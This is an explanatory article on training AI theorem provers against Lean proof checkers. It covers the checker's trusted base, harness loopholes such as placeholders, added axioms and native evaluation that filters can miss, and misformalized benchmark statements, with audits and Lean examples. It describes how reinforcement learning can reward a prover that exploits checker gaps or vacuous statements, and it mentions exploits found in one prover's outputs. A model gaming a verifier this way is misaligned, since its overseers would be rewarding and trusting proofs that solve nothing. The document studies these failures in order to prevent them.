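# Misformalized statements and checker loopholes when AI reasoning is trained against formal proof checkers

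## What a proof checker certifies and what it takes on trust

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking every step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. AI researchers now use proof assistants, especially Lean, to train language models in mathematics. The model writes a proof, the proof assistant checks it, and the result determines the reward. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that was trained this way and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This kind of training can also reward a model for proving the wrong statement, submitting an unfinished proof, or exploiting an error in the checker.

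The older way to grade reasoning is with a learned critic, a second model that scores the steps of an argument in ordinary language. The critic learns its standards from examples, so it gives some bad arguments high scores, and training a system on those scores pushes it toward such arguments. A formal checker applies written rules instead of learned ones, so many researchers propose it as a solution.

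In a small test described in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), a pseudonymous poster on the Lean community's forum, showed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a proof that Lean had accepted. Both models judged it invalid. Both found a real gap in another proof, but a second forum member, Thomas Zhu, noticed that o3 had also invented errors and that Opus 4 had missed real ones. The test is weak evidence about today's AI critics because the models date from spring 2025 and the poster suspected that the two cases were extreme.

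### From three lines of source to a checked proof

The design behind modern proof assistants goes back to the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas Govert de Bruijn. His Automath of 1967, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts, paired a formal language for statements and proofs with a small program that checked them. A small theorem, adapted from the tutorial chapter Lean's *Tactics*, shows how the idea works in Lean:

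```lean
theorem sandwich (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro hr
  exact And.intro hs hr
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language. It asserts "r and s and r" for any propositions r and s, given a proof `hr` of r and a proof `hs` of s. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands that each build part of a proof.

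A parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. Then comes the elaborator, the part of Lean that translates the compact source text into fully explicit expressions of a much simpler core language. From the first line it produces the statement `∀ (r s : Prop), r → s → r ∧ s ∧ r`, and it sets this as the goal. The rule `And.intro` makes a proof of "a and b" out of a proof of a and a proof of b. The first tactic applies the rule with `hr` in the first place, which leaves the goal `s ∧ r`; the second supplies `And.intro hs hr` and closes it. Out of the two tactics comes a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole proof:

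```lean
fun r s hr hs => ⟨hr, hs, hr⟩
```

The angle brackets abbreviate the two nested uses of `And.intro`.

The kernel runs only at this point. It is the small program inside the proof assistant that checks the finished proof term against the rules of the logic. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as an object of type "integer". To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Here `And.intro hs hr` has type `s ∧ r`. Putting `hr` in front gives a term of type `r ∧ (s ∧ r)`, which is the statement, since "and" groups to the right. If a faulty tactic had swapped the last two pieces, the term would have type `r ∧ r ∧ s`, and the kernel would reject it without using any information about what the tactic was meant to do.

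Nobody has to trust the tactics, however complicated they are, and *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a proof checker, makes the same point about compiled tactics. It uses computer scientist Adam Chlipala's definition of the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets when every search procedure must end in a proof term in a small kernel language. A reader deciding whether to believe the proof can then ignore bugs in the search. Rocq also separates proof search from proof checking, according to Rocq Prover's *Core language*.

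Because the checker is small, other people can also write their own version from scratch. Besides Lean's reference kernel in C++, a list from Lean (2026) includes nanoda and nanobruijn, both in Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean itself. If two independent kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

### What the kernel leaves open

The kernel certifies only that a term has a given type under the definitions and axioms in force. An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Lean's standard axioms are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, but any file may declare more. Lean's tutorial declares an axiom that the proposition `False` has a proof and derives 1 = 0 from it in one line, because anything follows from a contradiction.

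A theorem's own hypotheses may also contradict each other. A statement about a natural number "smaller than 3 and larger than 5" is vacuous, so any conclusion follows from its hypotheses, including a famous conjecture, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

Lean also offers two conveniences that work by adding axioms. A placeholder such as `sorry` closes a goal without proving it, so that a person can sketch a long proof and fill the holes later. Lean records the hole as an axiom named `sorryAx`. The tactic `native_decide` uses native evaluation, which settles a goal by running compiled code and trusting the answer. This is fast, but the reader must trust the Lean compiler and every hand-written substitute for a library function. The command `#print axioms` reveals both conveniences to a reader who knows what to look for. Native evaluation used to appear there under fixed names such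 as `Lean.trustCompiler`, but Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a proof-checking service, notes that Lean reworked these axioms in version 4.29. A filter that searches for the old name could therefore miss them, while one that permits only the three standard axioms would still catch them.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what it seems to mean. The strictest procedure described in Lean's reference manual uses a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. According to the manual, users must still trust the logic itself, the kernel's implementation of it, comparator's own code, the sandbox, and that the trusted statement contains no human error. Comparator has since gained an option to run a second kernel, nanoda, as well, so a mistake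 in one kernel need not be enough for a bad proof to be accepted. The Lean developer Mario Carneiro's list of what must be trusted, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces, adds the hardware and the operating system.

Adding more kernels cannot catch a human error in the statement, because no program in the trusted base has access to the intended mathematics. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, calls the formal statement the "trust anchor". In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, he argues that a person has to read the statement itself and confirm that it captures the intended mathematics, and that reading an AI's paraphrase is not enough.

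### How a checker becomes a reward

A prover, in what follows, is the model or system that writes formal proofs. Training one by reinforcement learning takes a stock of formal statements, many of which come from autoformalization, the translation of informal mathematics into formal statements or proofs by a language model. One round then goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a statement and asks the prover for a batch of attempts.
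2. The harness, the software around the checker that feeds it proofs and decides which ones earn a reward, puts each attempt into a file and runs Lean on it.
3. An accepted attempt gets reward 1 and every other attempt gets 0.
4. The training program adjusts the prover's weights so that attempts like the rewarded ones become more likely.

In a common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the last step compares each reward with the average of its batch. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 1/8, so the successful attempt gets a weight of +7/8 and each of the others gets −1/8. Many implementations also rescale these numbers. A single success on a hard problem therefore steers the whole update, even if the attempt succeeded by accident.

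Many provers use this 0-or-1 scheme. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), praises verifiers as reward signals because their feedback is binary, automatic and deterministic. *NanoProof* (2026) instead describes an open Lean prover that works one tactic at a time and receives a reward of −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree, so shorter proofs earn more. Under that rule, a loophole that closes the goal in a single tactic would earn more than any longer legitimate proof.

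### The chain from acceptance to a solved problem

Let F be the formal statement that the prover received. A reward of 1 deserves its name only if each line below implies the next:

1. The harness accepts the attempt.
2. The kernel has accepted a proof of F from permitted axioms alone.
3. F holds.
4. The attempt solves the informal problem.

A loophole in the harness breaks the step from 1 to 2. The harness may miss a placeholder, an added axiom, or a changed definition that lets the attempt prove something that only looks like F. A proof can also be missing without the kernel reporting an error. In the thread that GasStationManager started, Jason Rute pointed out that this can happen if Lean drops a theorem from the file altogether. The thread grew out of an exploit that forum members had found in proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

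In the step from 2 to 3, the danger is a soundness bug, a kernel error that lets a proof of a false statement through. Such bugs are rare, but Lean (2026) released a fix on 28 July 2026 for one that allowed any statement to be proved. A harness that permits a false axiom also allows proofs of false statements, even if the kernel has no bugs. A harness that permits native evaluation may do the same where the compiled code and the kernel would compute different answers.

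In misformalization, the last step fails because the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal problem, even though the prover has proved it correctly. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce a proof, warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it is not the Riemann hypothesis. Naskręcki (2026) also notes in a course, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, that a green checkmark can still certify the wrong theorem.

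Whichever step fails, the outcome is a false accept, an attempt that earns the reward without solving the intended problem. The training program receives a reward of 1, exactly as it would for a real solution. The probability that an attempt is a false accept is e = h + k + m, where h, k and m are the probabilities of a false accept in which the first failure is in the harness, in the kernel or the axioms it may use, and in the formalization, respectively. If Lean's logic is sound, a perfect kernel restricted to the three standard axioms makes k zero, but h and m can still be as large as before.

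### Why selection magnifies a small gap

An error rate of one in a thousand sounds harmless. Whether it is depends on how often the prover succeeds honestly. Let p be the probability that an attempt is a true proof that solves the intended problem. The harness accepts an attempt with probability e + p, so the share of false accepts among accepted attempts is

e / (e + p).

The table fixes e at 0.001 and makes the problem harder from row to row. The numbers are illustrative; nobody measured them.

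| Probability p of a true proof | False share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |
| 0.00001 | 99% |

In the last row, 100,000 attempts produce on average one true proof, 100 false accepts and 99,899 rejections. The checker judges almost all of the attempts correctly, but nearly all of the ones it accepts are wrong.

Both the low success rate and the large number of attempts are plausible. Tan reports that Goedel-Prover, another open prover, tried up to 25,600 candidates on its hardest problems. With the figures in the last row, a search that keeps the first accepted candidate would stop after about 990 attempts on average and return a false accept 99 times in 100. Training programs also seek out hard problems. The one in *NanoProof* concentrates on the edge of the prover's ability by giving less weight to theorems it has proved several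 times in a row and to those it has never proved. A false accept would take a hopeless theorem out of the never-proved group, so the prover would attempt it more often for a while.

The simplest training method teaches the prover to imitate its own accepted attempts. If it imitates them perfectly, its rate of cheating after one round equals the share of cheats among those accepted attempts. On the problem in the last row, the rate rises from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 99 in 100.

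Even this analysis treats each problem separately, which makes the training run look better than it is. A true proof usually proves only its own theorem, whereas a trick that gets past the harness may work on every theorem in the training set. False accepts from a thousand different problems can all reinforce the same few lines of text, so e rises on every problem at once. Honest skill also transfers between problems, or reinforcement learning would not work, but it transfers less completely than a universal trick. Misformalization is partly an exception, because each faulty statement has its own fault and only the habit of looking for faults transfers.

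In the forum thread, GasStationManager expected a "constant arms race", because a prover that explores enough will find any flaw in the checker, and training will reward the exploit without alerting anyone. Rute doubted that bugs must keep appearing. He thought the attack surface could become very low with a small amount of heavily inspected code and several independent checkers. The formula partly supports both views. A tenfold cut in e gains nothing if the next batch of problems is ten times harder. But a checker is a fixed program, so a loophole contributes zero once it has been closed, however small p becomes, whereas retraining a learned critic gives no comparable guarantee. Rute's remedy addresses h and k but not m, because a second kernel will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

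## Writing the formal statement and how it goes wrong

A formal statement usually starts as a sentence in a textbook or a contest paper. The person or model formalizing it chooses a type for each variable, finds library definitions that match the words, writes down the hypotheses (including those a mathematician would leave unstated), and writes the conclusion. For Lean, most of the definitions come from Mathlib, the community's mathematics library. Lean's elaborator rejects misspelt names and expressions of the wrong type, but it accepts a mistranslation that is well-typed.

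Writing a formal statement can be slow even for experts. Tan reports that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Peter Scholze's project to formalize a research-level result, a team of mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

Short problems go wrong too. FormalMATH is a collection of 5,560 Lean problems, one of five benchmarks that Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited. One of its problems concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, … in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version is:

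```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

The formal statement is wrong because `ℕ` includes 0. In Mathlib the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so at n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 2⁰ = 1. No sequence satisfies it, so the theorem is vacuously true.

The repair is to add the condition `0 < n` to both the hypothesis and the conclusion. Adding it only to the hypothesis makes the theorem false, because at n = 0 the conclusion still requires `0 ∣ a 0`, which holds only if `a 0` is 0, and no hypothesis restricts `a 0` any more.

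### What an error does to the statement

| Effect | What has happened | What an accepted proof is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Easier than intended | The statement covers only part of the problem or a special case | Part of a solution |
| Vacuous | The hypotheses contradict each other | Nothing |
| False | Some case meets the hypotheses but not the conclusion | No honest proof exists |
| True but about something else | The statement is a different theorem | A solution to another problem |

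A false statement adds nothing to m, the probability of a false accept caused by the formalization, because a correct kernel rejects every attempt to prove it. It still wastes computing time, and an accepted proof of it means the harness or the kernel has a flaw. Easier, vacuous and different statements all add to m.

A statement can also be true but harder than intended. Lean sets x/0 to 0, so an equation with many fractions has extra cases where a denominator is zero. In Rute's forum thread *ProverBench* (2025), Deming Xu described such a problem from miniF2F, a standard test for provers made up of 488 problems, mostly from contests. He could not get DeepSeek's prover to solve it, but he proved it himself by splitting into cases. A proof of the harder statement still solves the intended problem, so this kind of error reduces the rewards a prover earns without creating false ones.

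Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort errors by cause instead. Their "specification errors" leave content out and their "formalization errors" misstate it, and they expect omissions to make a problem easier. Dropping part of the conclusion does make it easier. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for when equality holds, and the usual miniF2F version contains only the inequality. But dropping a hypothesis generally makes a problem harder, since a theorem with fewer assumptions covers more cases. An early Lean version of a contest problem about the midpoints between 997 points did not require the points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is one midpoint instead of at least 1,991, so the statement is false.

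Even specialists looking for misformalizations can misjudge the effect of one, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues do in their main example of a missing hypothesis. The example is an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, the exercise is to find a subspace U that meets the null space of T only in 0 and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they say the result needs. The result also holds in infinite dimensions, because Lean's standard axioms provide the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and any complement of the null space can serve as U. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise, and a proof of it solves the exercise as a special case.

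### A vacuous statement worked through

Take the exercise "if x² = −1, then x⁴ = 1". Someone who thinks of x as an ordinary number will state it over the reals:

```lean
theorem over_reals (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = -1) : x ^ 4 = 1 := by
  exfalso
  linarith [sq_nonneg x]
```

The tactic `exfalso` swaps the goal for `False`. The library fact `sq_nonneg x` is that x² ≥ 0. With the hypothesis this gives 0 ≥ 1 after a little rearranging, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, closes the goal. The proof makes no use of the conclusion, so the same two lines prove a different one:

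```lean
theorem over_reals_wrong (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = -1) : x ^ 4 = 2 := by
  exfalso
  linarith [sq_nonneg x]
```

The faithful version uses the complex numbers, where i and −i satisfy the hypothesis:

```lean
theorem over_complex (x : ℂ) (h : x ^ 2 = -1) : x ^ 4 = 1 := by
  calc
    x ^ 4 = (x ^ 2) ^ 2 := by ring
    _ = (-1) ^ 2 := by rw [h]
    _ = 1 := by norm_num
```

Over ℂ the variant with x⁴ = 2 is false, because i⁴ = 1.

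Every line of the intended calculation also holds over the reals, so a reader who saw that proof would have no reason to suspect the statement. The fault would show only when someone tried to prove a wrong conclusion or looked for a number that satisfies the hypothesis. Over the natural numbers, Lean rejects `-1`, but a translator might get around the error by writing `0 - 1`, which equals 0 there. Then x must be 0, so x⁴ is 0 and the theorem is false.

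### The usual causes

| Cause | One line of Lean | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction of naturals | `(2 : ℕ) - 3 = 0` | True, because the result stops at 0 |
| Division by 0 | `(2 : ℝ) / 0 = 0` | True by convention |
| Division of naturals | `(1 : ℕ) / 4 = 0` | True, because Lean rounds down |
| Wrong number type | `∀ x : ℕ, 0 ≤ x` | True, but false for the integers |
| Quantifiers in the wrong order | `∃ m : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n < m` | False, although every n has a larger m |
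| Missing hypothesis | `∀ x : ℝ, x / x = 1` | False at x = 0 |
| Answer written in | `2 ^ 6 + 6 ^ 2 = 100` | True, but the solver no longer has to find 100 |
| Definition slightly off | `∑ k ∈ Finset.range 3, k = 3` | True, because the range is 0, 1, 2 |

The arithmetic conventions exist because every Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type. They are convenient inside the library but can cause errors when problems are translated into Lean. A FormalMATH problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The correct answer is that N contains all of M plus the number 1, which comes from b = 2. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b is 0 for every b up to 4. This makes N the set 5, 10, 17 and so on, while M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. M now contains N and also has the extra element 2, so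 the theorem is false.

Rounding also causes errors in exponents. The miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275` involves the fourth root of 11, which one version writes as 11 to the power `1 / 4`. Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out in Rute's thread that this exponent is a quotient of natural numbers, so it rounds down to 0. The root then becomes 1 and the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5, which is false, so the theorem is vacuously true. At least one prover had already used this contradiction to prove it.

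People who formalize problems disagree about whether a faithful statement should add the hypothesis that denominators are nonzero. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, corrected a contest equation with three fractions by deleting these hypotheses. They argue that the hypotheses were not in the contest text and make the proof easier. Joseph Myers, who formalizes olympiad problems, adds such conditions unless they are obvious, because in informal mathematics an equation with a fraction presupposes that the fraction makes sense. Myers's convention seems closer to how mathematicians read such an equation, and by that standard the older version was the faithful one. Any count of "discrepancies" therefore depends partly on the auditor's conventions.

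The order of quantifiers matters because m can depend on n in "for every n there is an m", but "there is an m such that for every n" requires the same m for all n. ProverBench, DeepSeek's set of 325 problems, contains a related fault. One problem is to prove that infinitely many fractions p/q approximate a number α to within 1/q². The Lean version requires such a fraction for each n, but the prover can use the same fraction every time, so one fraction is enough.

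A definition can look natural and still lack a necessary condition. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, included one about an infinite word with minimal period N. To express minimality, the translator wrote that no N′ smaller than N is a period. But every word repeats after 0 steps, so 0 counts as a period in Lean and the hypothesis contradicts itself. The translator should have written that no N′ with 0 < N′ < N is a period.

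Many contest problems ask the solver to find a value, but a formal theorem must make a definite claim, so translators often write the answer into the statement. One American contest problem is to maximize an expression in three nonnegative integers that add up to 12. The old miniF2F version contains only the claim that the expression is at most 112. The prover is given the answer and doesn't have to show that any triple reaches it.

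Ospanov and colleagues' competition edition leaves the answer to such an open problem as a separate definition for the prover to fill in. But if the problem is to find all pairs satisfying an equation, a prover can then define the answer as "the set of pairs satisfying the equation" and prove the theorem at once. Someone still has to judge whether the submitted definition solves the problem or only restates it.

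Machine translators sometimes assume the conclusion. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows two outputs of Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model that translates problems into Lean, for an exercise about proving that a sequence is arithmetic. One output includes "the sequence is arithmetic" among its hypotheses. The other sums the first n terms from a₀ to aₙ₋₁ instead of from a₁ to aₙ. The given equation then forces a₁ = a₀, a₂ = a₀ + 1/2 and a₃ = a₀ + 7/6, so the sequence isn't arithmetic and the theorem is false.

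The hardest errors to see come from library definitions that have familiar names but don't mean what readers expect. A miniF2F problem supposes that the cube root of r plus its reciprocal is 3 and concludes that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. For a negative r, Mathlib's power function follows a convention from complex analysis and returns half the cube root of |r|, a positive number, instead of the usual negative cube root. If r is −(3 + √5)³, about −143.6, the function returns about 2.618. Its reciprocal is about 0.382, and the two add up to exactly 3, so the hypothesis holds. But r³ + 1/r³ is negative, so the conclusion is false. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that a negative r refutes the original statement.

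Lean can also add variables to a statement without warning. When the `autoImplicit` setting is on, an undeclared name becomes a new variable that may take any value. In one ProverBench problem, the conclusion uses a number z that the author had introduced only inside an earlier hypothesis. Lean treats the z in the conclusion as a new, unrelated variable, so the theorem is false. Thomas Zhu recommended that everyone who formalizes with a language model turn the setting off.

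### How often audits find errors

Ospanov and colleagues did the most thorough audit of a single benchmark. They compared the formal and informal versions of all 488 miniF2F problems by hand, found discrepancies in more than half and corrected over 300 Lean statements. They found 16 statements unprovable and classed 88 others as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified, meaning that the goal had changed significantly. Statements that were too easy outnumbered impossible ones by about ten to one, and they are the worse error for anyone who rewards a model for proving the statements. Of the 36 excessively simplified problems in the validation half, one DeepSeek prover solved 26 before correction and 7 after.

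Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked much more material with a less precise method. Their programs search Lean statements for suspicious patterns and try to prove that a statement is false or vacuous. The programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of five benchmarks, and the researchers count 398 of these as proven. They warn against reading the counts as error rates, since the versions overlap and one statement can produce several findings.

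| Benchmark version | Problems | Proven findings |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full set | 5,560 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Lean 4 port of November 2023 | 488 | 13 |
| miniF2F-v2s and v2c, corrected | 488 each | 8 each |
| CombiBench | 100 | 1 |

For most of these benchmarks, the last column is better read as a lower bound on the number of faults. The programs can certify that a statement is false or empty, but they can't catch a true statement that is too easy, because there is nothing to refute. On miniF2F they certified at most 13 faults, while people who compared the problems one by one objected to more than half of those problems.

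The ProverBench row has the opposite problem. Of its 208 findings, 199 are axiom declarations, which the program flags without testing whether they are harmful. Some are very harmful. For example, one problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but the Lean file declares as an axiom that every linear function satisfies this equation, including the zero function. That implies 0 = 3, which makes every statement in the file provable. Other axioms only carry the result of part (a) of a problem over to part (b), as Zhu noted in Rute's thread. Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of the problems contained an axiom.

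The thread also describes errors in ProverBench that are unrelated to the axioms. Niels Voss looked at three consecutive number theory problems and found errors in all three, though three neighbouring problems are too few to generalize from. One of them concerns the remainder when the product of k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1 is divided by p, where p is prime. Voss noticed that the Lean version doesn't account for p = 2. Nobody in the thread mentioned that the Lean product also runs over the wrong range, from 0 to p − 2. For p = 7, this gives a remainder of 2 instead of the 4 that the theorem claims. A reviewer who stops at the first error can easily leave a statement false after correcting it.

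ProofNet, a set of 371 textbook exercises, has been corrected twice, first by Auguste Poiroux, who released ProofNet#, and then in 2026 by a group of experts, who produced ProofNet-Verified. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the repairs. The exercise again comes from Axler's textbook, where the scalars may be real or complex, but the original Lean statement covers only complex spaces. The book states this convention only in its earlier pages, so anyone who reads the exercise without them could miss the error.

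Formal statements of research problems can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues collect several cases from the formalization of Paul Erdős's open problems. The statement of Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0, and the statement of Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis. The formal version of Problem 124 was weaker than Erdős had intended, which people noticed only when an AI system found a trivial proof.

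The newest corrected editions of miniF2F are v2s, which keeps the simpler wording but makes the informal and formal versions agree, and v2c, which restores the contest wording. Both improve on the editions they replace but still have faults. The options for one contest problem include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the v2c statement printed in the paper lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The right answer, 2, is on both lists, so the theorem is still true. Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a Lean proof for every statement, yet in the later audit Ammanamanchi and colleagues report three counterexamples in each edition. The two claims cannot both be true of the same text, so the groups may have used different snapshots.

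Corrected statements also become outdated as Lean and Mathlib change. *Fyan* (2026) describes updating 859 statements from miniF2F and ProofNet to a recent version of Lean. Of these, 66 needed new notation for sums and 10 no longer elaborated. Another 14 turned out to be definitions, with nothing to prove.

### Human and machine translations

Ospanov and colleagues also had Lean experts grade machine translations of the miniF2F problems. On the test half of the original set, with one try per problem, the experts accepted 88% of the translations by Kimina-Autoformalizer and 55% of those by Herald, another specialized translator. They accepted 46% of those by OpenAI's general-purpose o4-mini, which could retry until its output compiled.

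Of the 488 human-written statements, 97, or 20%, were unprovable or excessively simplified. By these figures, most of the models did worse than people, but the best one did better, with experts rejecting only about 12% of its translations. The comparison is rough because the human figure leaves out milder discrepancies and the specialized translators may have seen miniF2F in training. Their accuracy fell when Ospanov and colleagues gave them the corrected wording of v2s, while o4-mini's rose. With the contest wording of v2c, Kimina-Autoformalizer failed on about a quarter of the problems even with 128 tries. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with single statements.

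Human and machine errors also differ in kind. Many human errors look like choices, such as leaving out the harder half of a problem or writing in the answer to get something provable. Machines also write in answers. Given an inequality to solve, o4-mini worked out the solution while translating and put it into the statement. But Yu and colleagues also show a circular theorem, with its conclusion among the hypotheses, which a person who knows Lean seems less likely to write.

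### Why theories are harder than single statements

Most of the definitions in a contest problem come from Mathlib, where many people have used them. In a new theory, the translator writes the definitions too, and an error in a definition affects every theorem that mentions it. People can notice a false lemma because nobody can prove it, but Lean accepts a wrong definition without reporting an error.

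Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 to turn a logic textbook into 4,076 Lean declarations. One early lemma, the soundness of a proof system, depends on 79 of them. If each had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 79 were right would be 0.99⁷⁹, or about 45%. At 95% each, it would be under 2%. This only illustrates how quickly small error rates add up, because real errors are not independent and some would not change the lemma's meaning.

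One of the agents' errors was in a rule for proving "for all x, P(x)". The rule allows this conclusion from a proof of P(y) if y is arbitrary, meaning that no assumption mentions it. The textbook gives this condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without the condition, the rule can be used to conclude "every number is even" from the assumption "y is even". Lean accepted the definition because a faulty rule can still be well-formed, and the pipeline's early checks also missed the error. Later, an agent kept failing to prove a theorem about the system and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the dependencies back to the missing condition.

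Feng and colleagues report that when agents inherit a wrong definition, they tend to patch around it, and further unfaithful statements build on it until someone reverts the whole chain. The experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The 30% is the closest figure here to an error rate for 2026 models on a whole theory, although some of the rewritten originals may not have been wrong. On the benchmark made from the finished library, the best of 17 models scored 20.3% at translation. A program compares each answer with the reference version and can reject a correct answer written in an unusual form, so the remaining 79.7% are not all misformalizations.

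Proof attempts exposed the missing condition, but they can do this only where someone finishes the proof. Feng and colleagues formalized 145 textbook theorems and lemmas, of which 81 have complete machine-checked proofs. The other 64 depend more heavily on the experts' reading.

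## Testing a statement before it is used

The kernel has no access to the informal problem, so it can't verify that a formal statement matches it. Someone could write a second formal statement in Lean to capture the intended meaning and prove that the two are equivalent, but the second would also need checking against the English. A person or a language model therefore still has to compare a formal statement with the informal problem.

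### Looking for faults in the statement alone

A prover can find some faults without seeing the informal problem. Suppose the theorem has the form "for every x, if H(x) then C(x)". The prover can refute it by finding an x that satisfies H but not C, or show that it is vacuous by deriving `False` from H(x) for an arbitrary x. Lean checks either proof, so a successful one shows that the formal statement is false or vacuous, although the error may have come from the source. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) took 227 statements from university textbooks and flagged 18 that were false as written or had lost their context during extraction.

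A failed attempt proves little, because the prover may be too weak. For vacuity there is a better check, which is to exhibit something that satisfies the hypotheses. For the exercise about x² = −1, one line is enough:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℂ, x ^ 2 = -1 := ⟨Complex.I, Complex.I_sq⟩
```

This proves that the complex version is not vacuous. Nobody can write such a line for the version over the reals.

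Trying small values catches errors in edge cases, such as n = 0 in the FormalMATH problem about divisors. It would miss the counterexample to the cube root problem, where r is about −143.6.

A definition makes no claim to refute, so the formalizer tests it by proving facts that should follow if it is right. For example, a word that repeats one letter forever should have minimal period 1. The proof of this fact fails under the faulty condition in CombiBench, which lets 0 count as a period.

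If the statement contains an answer, a useful test is to change the answer and check whether the statement is still provable. In the old miniF2F version of the maximization problem, the theorem is still provable with 113 in place of 112, so the statement doesn't establish that 112 is the maximum.

A statement can pass all these tests and still be the wrong theorem. If the translator has added an unnecessary hypothesis, the statement may be true, satisfiable and too easy, and only a comparison with the informal problem will reveal the error. In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a filter that takes less work and can also catch easy statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to discard statements that were oversimplified or had contradictory conditions, though its judgments aren't backed by proofs.

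### Asking a model to compare the two texts

A model judge decides whether the informal problem and the Lean statement mean the same thing. It needs no reference translation, so a project can use it on any problem.

*CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 500 pairs, half of them correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, accepted 17.2% of the wrong statements and rejected 4.4% of the correct ones. The test probably overstates the judges' accuracy, because 50 of the 250 wrong statements don't compile. If Gemini caught all of those, it accepted 43 of the other 200, or 21.5%. Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to be a stricter judge. The share of wrong statements it accepted fell from 24.8% to 14.4%, but the share of correct ones it rejected rose from 4.0% to 11.6%.

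A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on where the errors come from. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on errors that a language model had deliberately put into correct statements, whereas most of the wrong statements in the CriticLean test come from real translation attempts. The table gives the share of wrong statements that each of two older models accepted in each test.

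| Judge | Inserted errors, miniF2F | Inserted errors, ProofNet | CriticLean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.8% | 20.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.1% | 9.2% | 60.0% |

The prompts and problems differed too, so the kind of error may not explain the whole gap. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, found a similar drop for a single judge. They sorted errors into 28 types, had Claude Sonnet 4 insert them into correct statements, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect them. On inserted errors it reached an F1 of 0.881, against 0.880 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged errors that are real, with recall, the share of real errors that are flagged. Both scores are only slightly above the 0.85 or so that a judge would get by rejecting everything, because about three quarters of the test pairs are wrong.

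On ConsistencyCheck, a collection of naturally occurring errors from miniF2F and ProofNet, the same model scored 0.596, where rejecting everything would score about 0.5. It caught 65% of the errors, and almost half of its alarms were false. GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.740. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 49% of the errors, but 92% of its alarms were correct. The trained model also identifies the faulty piece of code and proposes a correction. On inserted errors, it got the location right 75% of the time and the correction right 73% of the time.

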